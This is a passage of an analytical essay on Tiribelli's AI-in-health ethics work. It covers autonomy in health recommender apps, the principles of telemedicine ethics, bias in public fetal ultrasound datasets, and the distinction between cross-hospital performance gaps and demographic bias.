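An app built on Tiribelli's proposals would first ask him what matters most to him. If he said his fast and the evening prayers at the mosque, the app would move his meals and drinks to the hours between sunset and dawn and replace the step target with a walk to the mosque and back. It would also offer to introduce him to other older people who fast and want to stay fit.

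The case is harder if he takes insulin, because fasting could then cause dangerously low blood sugar. When a preference conflicts with a health goal, Tiribelli and Calvaresi want the system to give the user educational advice and an explanation he or she can understand. The app could explain the danger and urge him to see his doctor before Ramadan. He might then decide not to fast, since Islam exempts people who are ill. He would have changed his behaviour for a reason he accepts, without giving up his faith.

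### Six risks and the return of competency

Tiribelli and Calvaresi identify six risks of health recommenders: inaccurate or harmful advice, loss of privacy, restricted choice, opacity, unfairness, and social pressure or isolation. They argue that all six threaten autonomy, and they sort the threats by the condition of autonomy each one undermines. The table gives examples.

| Condition | Examples of threats | Proposed safeguards |
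|---|---|---|
| Competency | Unreadable consent forms; loss of skills through over-reliance | Adapt the interface, content and consent process to the user's abilities |
| Authenticity | Advice based on stereotypes; hidden commercial interests | Provide a confidential space for values; explain advice; disclose interests |
| Social recognition ("relatedness" in the paper) | Surveillance by carers; diets that keep people from social events | Let users choose their circle, leave a group and ask for support |

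The paper reintroduces competency, although it repeats the earlier criticisms of it. Tiribelli and Calvaresi mostly treat competency as something designers should support rather than a test users must pass, which improves on the 2023 account. A woman with a failing memory has the same claim to run her own life as anyone else, but she can't exercise that claim through a consent form she doesn't understand.

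The framework is less useful for diagnosing a particular fault, because it lists the same five risks under both competency and authenticity. If a designer finds that an app is opaque, for example, the framework doesn't show which of the two conditions to repair.

### What the evidence on persuasive technology shows

Tiribelli also co-authored *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications* (Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of software that tries to persuade people to change their health behaviour, which includes many health recommenders. The review covers 92 papers on topics such as weight, exercise, wellbeing and chronic disease, selected from 220 collected in a search of five databases for work published between 2010 and 2024.

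About 60% of the studies were purely conceptual, and only 13% covered more advanced prototypes or tested systems. Calvaresi and colleagues report that 36% of studies achieved their aims and 56% partly did. The 36% figure needs caution because the accompanying list sorts only about 30 of the 92 studies by outcome. They also report that no study focused on long-term effects, though an app that gets people walking for six weeks may have no effect on how they live a year later.

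Some of the findings fit Tiribelli's account. The most common requirement in the studies was that a system should adapt to the user's needs, surroundings and social context, and the most common drawback was a failure to do so. Users also complained that explanations were too generic or too complicated. One reaction was "how this applies to me?". These results suggest that poor personalisation is a problem, but they don't show that asking people about their deepest values would solve it.

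Only three of the papers dealt with ethics in any depth. One of them, Jacobs (2020), discusses MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app that many people with eating disorders use. Its rewards and comparisons with other users can worsen their condition. Yet 20 studies in the review counted social support, sharing or comparison as an advantage. Tiribelli's distinction between recognition and pressure is useful here because the same feature can encourage one user and harm another.

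Neither autonomy paper reports a trial of the proposed design, and the review doesn't describe one. A trial could randomly assign people to a standard app or one that asks about their values. After a year, researchers could compare how many people still used each app, how active they were and whether they felt their choices were their own.

### Intimate data, harmful values and narrow circles

Tiribelli's design requires an app to have information about a person's religion, friendships and deepest commitments, which is more intimate than a step count. In a footnote she sets privacy aside as a well-covered topic and points to techniques such as federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place. But the retired teacher's app would still need information about his fast to plan around it. The 2024 paper takes the problem more seriously. It notes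 that collaborative filtering can leak personal data, and it proposes barring companies from using what people share about their values to manipulate them for commercial gain. A designer could go further and store only the constraint (no food or drink from dawn to sunset for these four weeks) without the reason, though others could still guess the reason from the dates.

Harmful values are a more serious difficulty. Someone with anorexia may sincerely value thinness above all else, and a system that based its advice on that value would help her starve. Tiribelli could reply that the value isn't authentic because illness or social pressure produced it, but then the system needs a way to tell which values are authentic. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain why this is hard. Theories based on endorsement have trouble with people who endorse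 desires that someone else implanted in them. Theories based on a desire's origin have trouble specifying which origins disqualify it, since all desires have causes.

Oppression can shape preferences less visibly. Suppose a woman tells the app that looking after her grandchildren matters more to her than an exercise class. This may be her ground project, or she may have adapted her wishes to what her family expects. Her answers can't show which is true, so the app should respect her priority and still mention the class from time to time. For the woman with anorexia, a system needs a limit that her stated values can't override. Tiribelli and Calvaresi say that recommendations must not harm the user's health, but they would address conflicts between preferences and health goals with explanation and educational advice, which would be too weak to protect her.

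Behaviour change is often the whole purpose of a health app. A ban on reshaping meaningful preferences would still let an app help a smoker who wants to quit, because she endorses that preference. If a smoker regards smoking as one of the great pleasures of her life, however, the app could only inform her. The 2024 paper is more accepting of persuasion, as long as people keep their freedom of choice. Jacobs makes this condition more precise by proposing that users consent to the goal, the methods of persuasion, the kinds of interaction and the use of their data. A smoker could then accept daily reminders but refuse messages that call her habit disgusting, which some apps send.

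Matching people by their values could also narrow their experience. The retired teacher might meet only people who fast, pray and walk as he does. Tiribelli and Calvaresi concede that connecting similar people can create epistemic bubbles, in which members rarely hear other views, and can worsen negative feelings. Their safeguards let him leave a group but don't introduce him to anyone different. Tiribelli's earlier suggestion that systems should also recommend new activities would help more.

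### Conversational health assistants

Both autonomy papers describe systems that select from a stock of items. The chatbots that people consulted about their health in 2025 and 2026 write a new answer to each question, so the account of filtering fits them poorly. (The 2025 review does include an early relative, a nutrition coach that negotiates with users over recipes.)

The authenticity conditions carry over to chatbots more easily. The retired teacher can tell a chatbot that he is fasting and get a suitable meal plan, even if its designers never thought of Ramadan. He does have to mention it, though, and a chatbot that readily goes along with its users could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Social recognition is harder to achieve. Tiribelli wants software to connect people with others who share their commitments, but someone could talk to a chatbot every evening without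 meeting any such people.

### Where autonomy and fairness meet

The texts contain little about how autonomy and fairness are related. Tiribelli's 2023 article cites the fairness paper once, on the point that data may fail to capture the user as a specific person. The 2024 paper cites it to support using moral philosophy to define AI principles, and lists unfair recommendations among the threats to autonomy.

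The other parallels are a matter of interpretation. The redefinitions of fairness and autonomy both start from a narrow concept (the absence of bias and control through information, respectively) and add a social dimension. Both also rely on ground projects, though only the fairness paper attributes the term to Bernard Williams. Respect for particular individuals and the authenticity conditions require much the same attention to what a person is trying to do with her life. The two uses of "recognition" are less alike, because recognition respect in the fairness paper is an attitude owed equally to everyone, while social recognition in the autonomy papers is support that people need from others to act with confidence.

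Fairness and autonomy can also conflict. Suppose a city has 100 free places in a physiotherapist-led walking group and far more people who could benefit. On Giovanola and Tiribelli's account, fairness gives the city a reason to favour the worst off. If the retired teacher is poor and in bad health, a model might put him near the top of the list. But he doesn't think of himself as disadvantaged, and he never chose the group's target of 10,000 steps. The city would violate his autonomy if it imposed either the label or the target on him.

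Following stated preferences alone would not be fair either, because people who have had few opportunities may ask for little. In *Designing Health Recommender Systems to Promote Health Equity*, Figueroa, Torkamaan and colleagues (2025) report that current systems have had limited reach and effectiveness among poorer people and ethnic minorities. They want designers to consider both preferences and structural barriers, such as poor access to care or healthy food.

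The city can reduce the conflict by offering the teacher a place without choosing his goal for him. It could tell him that a place is available and why he qualifies, and let him decline it or use it to train for his walk to the mosque. But the city would still have classed him as disadvantaged before he had any say, because with only 100 places it can't favour the worst off without deciding who they are.

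## The principles applied to telemedicine, medical imaging and infant monitoring

Tiribelli wrote *Ethics Principles for Artificial Intelligence-Based Telemedicine for Public Health* (2023) with Annabelle Monnot, Syed Shah, Anmol Arora, Ping Toong and Sokanha Kong. Public health looks after a population as well as individual patients, for instance when a city offers a walking group to its worst-off residents. Telemedicine is care at a distance, such as by video call or by monitoring a patient at home. AI can help by sorting requests by urgency or interpreting the readings from home monitoring.

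More than 80 ethics frameworks for AI existed, but according to Tiribelli and her co-authors, none specifically addressed AI and telemedicine in public health. The Pan American Health Organization's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Health* comes close, with eight guiding principles for public health AI in general.

### Six principles from three fields

The telemedicine paper combines AI ethics, medical ethics (including work on telehealth) and public health ethics. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026) reuse the paper's table of principles in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, in a version labelled as adapted from Tiribelli's. The last column below applies each principle to a hypothetical service that monitors people with heart failure at home.

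| Principle | What it asks for | In the heart failure service |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and non-maleficence | Safe, accurate AI; uninterrupted care; less illness and death | Test the alerts on similar patients and keep a nurse on call in case the system fails |
| Autonomy | Human oversight, privacy, consent, respect for choices and communal ties | Let the patient decide whether her daughter sees her readings |
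| Justice and fairness | Equity in access, data and outcomes; a say for those affected | Lend monitors to people who can't buy one |
| Explicability | Intelligible and reliable AI; truthful disclosure | Tell the patient which reading set off an alert |
| Responsibility and accountability | Regulatory approval, liability, redress | Name who answers for a missed alert |
| Sustainability and responsiveness | Lasting benefit to health, work and the environment; cost-effectiveness | Check that the benefit justifies the money and energy |

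Most of these principles are close to the World Health Organization's list, but drawing on several fields adds to it. Under justice, for example, medical ethics contributes distributive and socio-relational justice, the two sides of fairness in Giovanola and Tiribelli's account. Public health ethics adds procedural justice, which gives the affected public a part in decisions. Accountability is also a separate principle here, whereas *AI4People*, an influential 2018 framework, treats it as one half of explicability, alongside intelligibility.

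### Equity between countries

The table's most useful requirement for global health equity is that equity should extend to access, use, design, data and outcomes. A model that is equally accurate in every country could still widen the health gap between countries if only rich ones could afford to run it.

The table doesn't cover how to divide limited resources. Suppose a health ministry can pay for either AI-supported video consultations in its cities or telephone nurses for its villages. Under Rawls's difference principle, which the fairness paper uses, the ministry should choose the nurses if villagers are worse off and would benefit from them. The principle is less useful to a donor choosing between two countries, because Rawls declined to apply it across borders.

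Portincasa and colleagues want public health bodies to pilot equity-focused guidelines in a range of settings, including low- and middle-income countries. A core criterion would be whether developers had worked with population health professionals. In a 2026 essay in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Terry Adirim calls for equity impact assessments, according to APHA's *AJPH Highlights the Need for Stronger Governance for Ethical Implementation*. Such an assessment could at least make the ministry estimate who would benefit from each option before choosing one.

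### When a service needs everyone's data

Autonomy can conflict with population benefit when a service works only if most people take part. Suppose a health authority looks for outbreaks in readings from home thermometers. If many people in one district refuse to share their data, the authority may miss an outbreak there. The autonomy row of the table includes both self-determination, which supports their refusal, and solidarity, which supports sharing, but it doesn't rank the two.

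Public health ethics has conditions for such cases, but Portincasa and colleagues garble one of them as "least necessity of public justification". This seems to merge three conditions that public health ethicists usually list separately: a measure must be necessary, it must infringe on people's freedom as little as possible, and the authority must justify it publicly. Read literally, the phrase would favour less public justification, the opposite of what Forst's right to justification requires.

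*Telemedicine and Haemodialysis Care during the COVID-19 Pandemic* uses conditions of this kind to decide whether dialysis centres in Singapore should rely more on telemedicine to keep patients and staff apart, at a time when nobody knew how much this would slow the virus. It justifies the change on grounds of precaution, which allows action against serious and foreseeable risks before the evidence is certain. The review also requires proportionality, meaning the expected public benefit must significantly outweigh the burdens on patients and the health system. A hospital can try to make that comparison, but it still has to decide how much weight to give a lost face-to-face appointment.

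### From principles to a checklist

Portincasa and colleagues say little about the six principles individually. They treat telemedicine as a case study, then turn to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment that a European Commission expert group published in 2020, because they think projects need "a verifiable mechanism" to show that they follow the principles from day to day.

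Each of ALTAI's seven requirements is matched with evidence that a project could produce. For human oversight, this includes a way for clinicians to overrule the system and a plan for handling low-confidence outputs. For fairness, it includes results for each subgroup of patients and records of consultation with the community. For accountability, it includes complete logs and a way to seek redress. This is much more useful to a developer than the original table. But ALTAI is a self-assessment, and a documented complaints procedure doesn't prove that any patient has obtained a remedy.

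They also recommend counterfactual audits, which test whether a model's recommendation would change if a patient's race, sex or social background were different and everything else clinically relevant stayed the same. They expect these audits to reveal hidden proxies too, but the cost-predicting program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows how hard that is. Race was not an input, so an auditor who only changed the race in a patient's record would get the same score and might pass the program. To find the bias, the auditor would have to model how race affects access to care and therefore spending.

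### What the fetal ultrasound datasets leave out

*Uncovering ethical biases in publicly available fetal ultrasound datasets* (2025), by Fiorentino, Moccia, Mariachiara Di Cosmo, Emanuele Frontoni, Giovanola and Tiribelli, applies the principle of fairness to a much narrower problem, bias in the public ultrasound images that researchers use to train models. These models recognise standard planes (the fixed cross-sections in which clinicians examine a fetus), outline organs or measure growth. The team found five public datasets and could examine four, because details of the fifth, A-AFMA, are available only to participants in a research competition.

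| Dataset | Images | Women | Source | Ultrasound machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FETAL_PLANES_DB | 12,400 | 1,792 | Two hospitals in Barcelona | Six, of four models |
| FASSD | About 1,500 | 169 | One hospital in Brazil | Three models |
| HC18 | 1,334 | 551 | One hospital in the Netherlands | Two models |
| MFUSPAC | 450 | 125 | Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria | Five models |

The African dataset has the widest geographical spread but only about 3% of the images. Each of the other datasets comes from a single country, and Fiorentino and colleagues point out that information on the women's nationality is missing.

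The datasets also cover a narrow range of pregnancies. None includes twins, so a model trained on them gets no examples of twin-to-twin transfusion syndrome, a dangerous condition in which blood flows unevenly between twins who share a placenta. HC18 contains only normal heads. FASSD excludes premature pregnancies and fetal anomalies, though it does include women with gestational diabetes or pre-eclampsia. FETAL_PLANES_DB and MFUSPAC have no images from the first trimester.

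The equipment can mislead a model in less obvious ways. In FETAL_PLANES_DB, the images of the cervix come from a vaginal probe and all the others from an abdominal one, so a model might learn to recognise the probe instead of the anatomy. Fiorentino and colleagues describe HC18 as using only GE machines, although they write that every dataset covers at least two manufacturers. HC18 also lacks details of the probe. A single sonographer labelled the images in HC18 and another labelled those in FETAL_PLANES_DB, so each set of labels may reflect one person's habits.

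Fiorentino and colleagues did not measure whether the gaps affect model performance. They argue that the gaps may cause errors, such as underestimating head size, which could lead to an unnecessary early delivery. They acknowledge that they identified and classified biases without quantifying them.

Fiorentino and colleagues favoured large datasets and excluded some file formats, so their findings apply to a set of common benchmarks, not to everything researchers can download. Anver, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 databases in *Publicly Available Fetal Ultrasound Databases*, while *On the public dissemination and open sourcing of ultrasound resources* (2025) counted five fetal datasets among 72 public ultrasound datasets.

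For the long term, Fiorentino and colleagues recommend collecting data from more regions and kinds of pregnancy, and having more experts label the images. Video would also preserve how a sonographer moves the probe to find the right plane. In the short term, hospitals could use federated learning, and developers could generate synthetic images of rare conditions. However, the researchers note that a few large hospitals can dominate a federated model, and that repeated training on synthetic images can amplify bias.

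They also call for regular ethical audits and for "ethics by design", which includes training engineers and clinicians to recognise their own biases. Tiribelli is involved in a project on such training, EthicAI4CARE, subtitled "Implementing Ethics by Design in AI: A Training Framework for the Healthcare Sector". The University of Macerata lists it as a 36-month international project that started in 2024, but the entry gives no curriculum or results.

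The fetal ultrasound paper cites Giovanola and Tiribelli's fairness paper as one of three sources for its list of biases. But the fairness checks it recommends are mostly statistical measures, such as parity between groups, which Giovanola and Tiribelli consider insufficient. The recommendations don't include compensatory tools or the right to justification. The ultrasound paper therefore draws more on the fairness paper's survey of biases than on its new definition of fairness.

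Newer datasets can repeat the same gaps. *Measurement-Oriented Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Automated Fetal Head Biometry* describes images collected in Bursa, Türkiye, between July 2025 and January 2026. It reports the women's ages, but all 206 pregnancies were healthy and none involved twins.

### Testing a model at another hospital

In *A multicentre benchmark dataset for comprehensive landmark-based fetal ultrasound biometry*, Di Vece, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured one of the effects that Fiorentino and colleagues had argued for. They combined images from FETAL_PLANES_DB, HC18 and University College London Hospital into a dataset of 4,513 images from four hospitals and seven ultrasound devices. They count 1,904 subjects, but this probably overstates the number of women, because 806 of those subjects come from part of HC18, and all of HC18 covers only 551 women.

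They trained a model to mark the two ends of a structure, such as the thigh bone (femur), whose length indicates growth. They measure error as the average distance between the model's endpoints and the expert's, divided by the structure's true length. For a femur 60 mm long, an error of 0.03 means the endpoints are off by about 2 mm on average.

| Training images | Test images | Error, head width | Error, femur length |
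|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | Barcelona | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Barcelona | London | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| London | London | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| All sources | London | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Developers who tested the Barcelona model only on Barcelona images would have thought it excellent. The femur error in London is very large because the model often marks the wrong thigh bone when two are visible, which puts both endpoints far from where they should be.

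Training on all the sources solved the problem in London, though the London test set had only 49 images of heads and 39 of femurs. The training data also included other London images, so the experiment shows that varied data helps at hospitals that contributed some of it, but it doesn't test the model at a hospital that contributed none.

### Why a gap between hospitals is not demographic bias

Di Vece and colleagues measured a shift between sites. Hospitals use different machines, and their sonographers frame images differently, so a model can fail when moved to another hospital even if the patients are similar. Demographic bias is a difference in performance between patient groups and can exist within a single hospital.

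Suppose a model has an average error of 3% at hospital A, which has a new machine, and 9% at hospital B, which has an old one, and that within each hospital it is equally accurate for everyone. If 80% of women from an ethnic minority go to B but only 20% of other women do, the average error is 7.8% for the minority and 4.2% for the others. This is unfair to the minority, and adapting the model to B's machine would correct it. Suppose instead that the error is 9% for minority women and 3% for other women at both hospitals. If the hospitals serve similar populations, comparing them would show no difference in error, and new machines might not help.

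The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because its files identify the machine and the subject but include no demographic data. All four hospitals are also in western Europe, so the benchmark varies more in equipment than in populations.

Fiorentino and colleagues support their concern about nationality with studies showing that average fetal measurements differ between populations. But better training data wouldn't stop a doctor from misjudging a fetus's growth by comparing a model's correct head measurement with the wrong chart.

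Researchers can measure demographic bias when they have demographic data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports large, systematic differences between patient groups across five datasets. All five record sex and age, and two also record race.

### Skin cancer and preterm infants

A model's risks also depend on who uses it. In *Ethical implications of artificial intelligence in skin cancer diagnostics*, published online in 2024, Syed Shah, Daniel Arecco, Heather Draper, Tiribelli, Eli Harriss and Rubeta Matin organise their analysis around use cases. A hypothetical classifier used both in a phone app and by a dermatologist shows why this is useful. If the app wrongly tells someone that a mole is harmless, she may put off seeing a doctor, with nobody else there to notice the mistake. The dermatologist can examine the mole herself and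 order a biopsy, so the greater danger is that she trusts the software too much. Explicability for the app's user would mean a plain warning about what the app can miss. The dermatologist would also need to know how accurate the classifier is on different skin tones.

Preterm infants can neither use a monitoring system nor consent to it. *Accountable Deep-Learning-Based Vision Systems for Preterm Infant Monitoring* (2023), by Migliorelli, Tiribelli, Alessandro Cacciatore, Giovanola, Frontoni and Sara Moccia, emphasizes accountability. Under ALTAI, accountability covers auditability, risk management and redress. For a camera system that tracks a baby's movements, this would require at least a record of what the software detected, which version was running and how staff responded, so that parents could find out what went wrong if staff missed a warning.

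Cacciatore, Migliorelli and colleagues had considered the energy use of this kind of monitoring in a 2022 paper subtitled "Green AI or Red AI?", which contrasts efficient models with those that gain accuracy through more and more computing power. This concern is unusual in the field, and only 39 of the 673 papers that Ihaddouchen and colleagues reviewed discussed sustainability in depth.

### Are the principles too general?

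*The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* (2025) argues that the four biomedical principles give limited guidance for concrete decisions in digital innovation and public health. Part of the difficulty is deciding whom the principles are meant to protect. According to international guidelines for epidemiological studies, first adopted in 1991, public health research studies a community or other group rather than an individual. It is less clear who can consent for a district than for a single patient, whom a doctor can ask directly.

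*Ethics of AI in healthcare*, a review, sorted the ethical issues in 227 papers under the four principles and found the principles comprehensively applicable. A defender of the principles could cite this finding, but it is weak evidence that they guide decisions. For example, the dispute over the thermometer data fits easily under autonomy and beneficence, yet the health authority still doesn't know whether to let people opt out.

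The fetal ultrasound work is a better reply because it combines a principle with facts about a specific technology. Fiorentino and colleagues say that hospitals should use a model only in the trimesters for which it has been validated. A manufacturer can put that in the instructions, and a hospital can check it before each scan. The same reasoning would rule out use on twins until someone has tested the model on them. Fairness is too general to produce such rules by itself, but it gave the researchers a reason to look for gaps in testing.

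The principle had only a limited effect in this case. It led to an inspection of the datasets and some specific requirements, but the performance measurements came from Di Vece and colleagues, who were studying variation between hospitals and machines. Neither paper reports that a hospital changed or withdrew a model as a result.

Specific rules can also conflict, just as principles do. Recording each woman's age and ethnic origin serves fairness, but it may put her privacy at risk, and the telemedicine paper defines autonomy to include privacy. MFUSPAC has only 25 women from each country, so those two facts could be enough to identify someone. Researchers could keep the demographic data in a separate file with restricted access, but other researchers would then need permission to check the dataset for bias.
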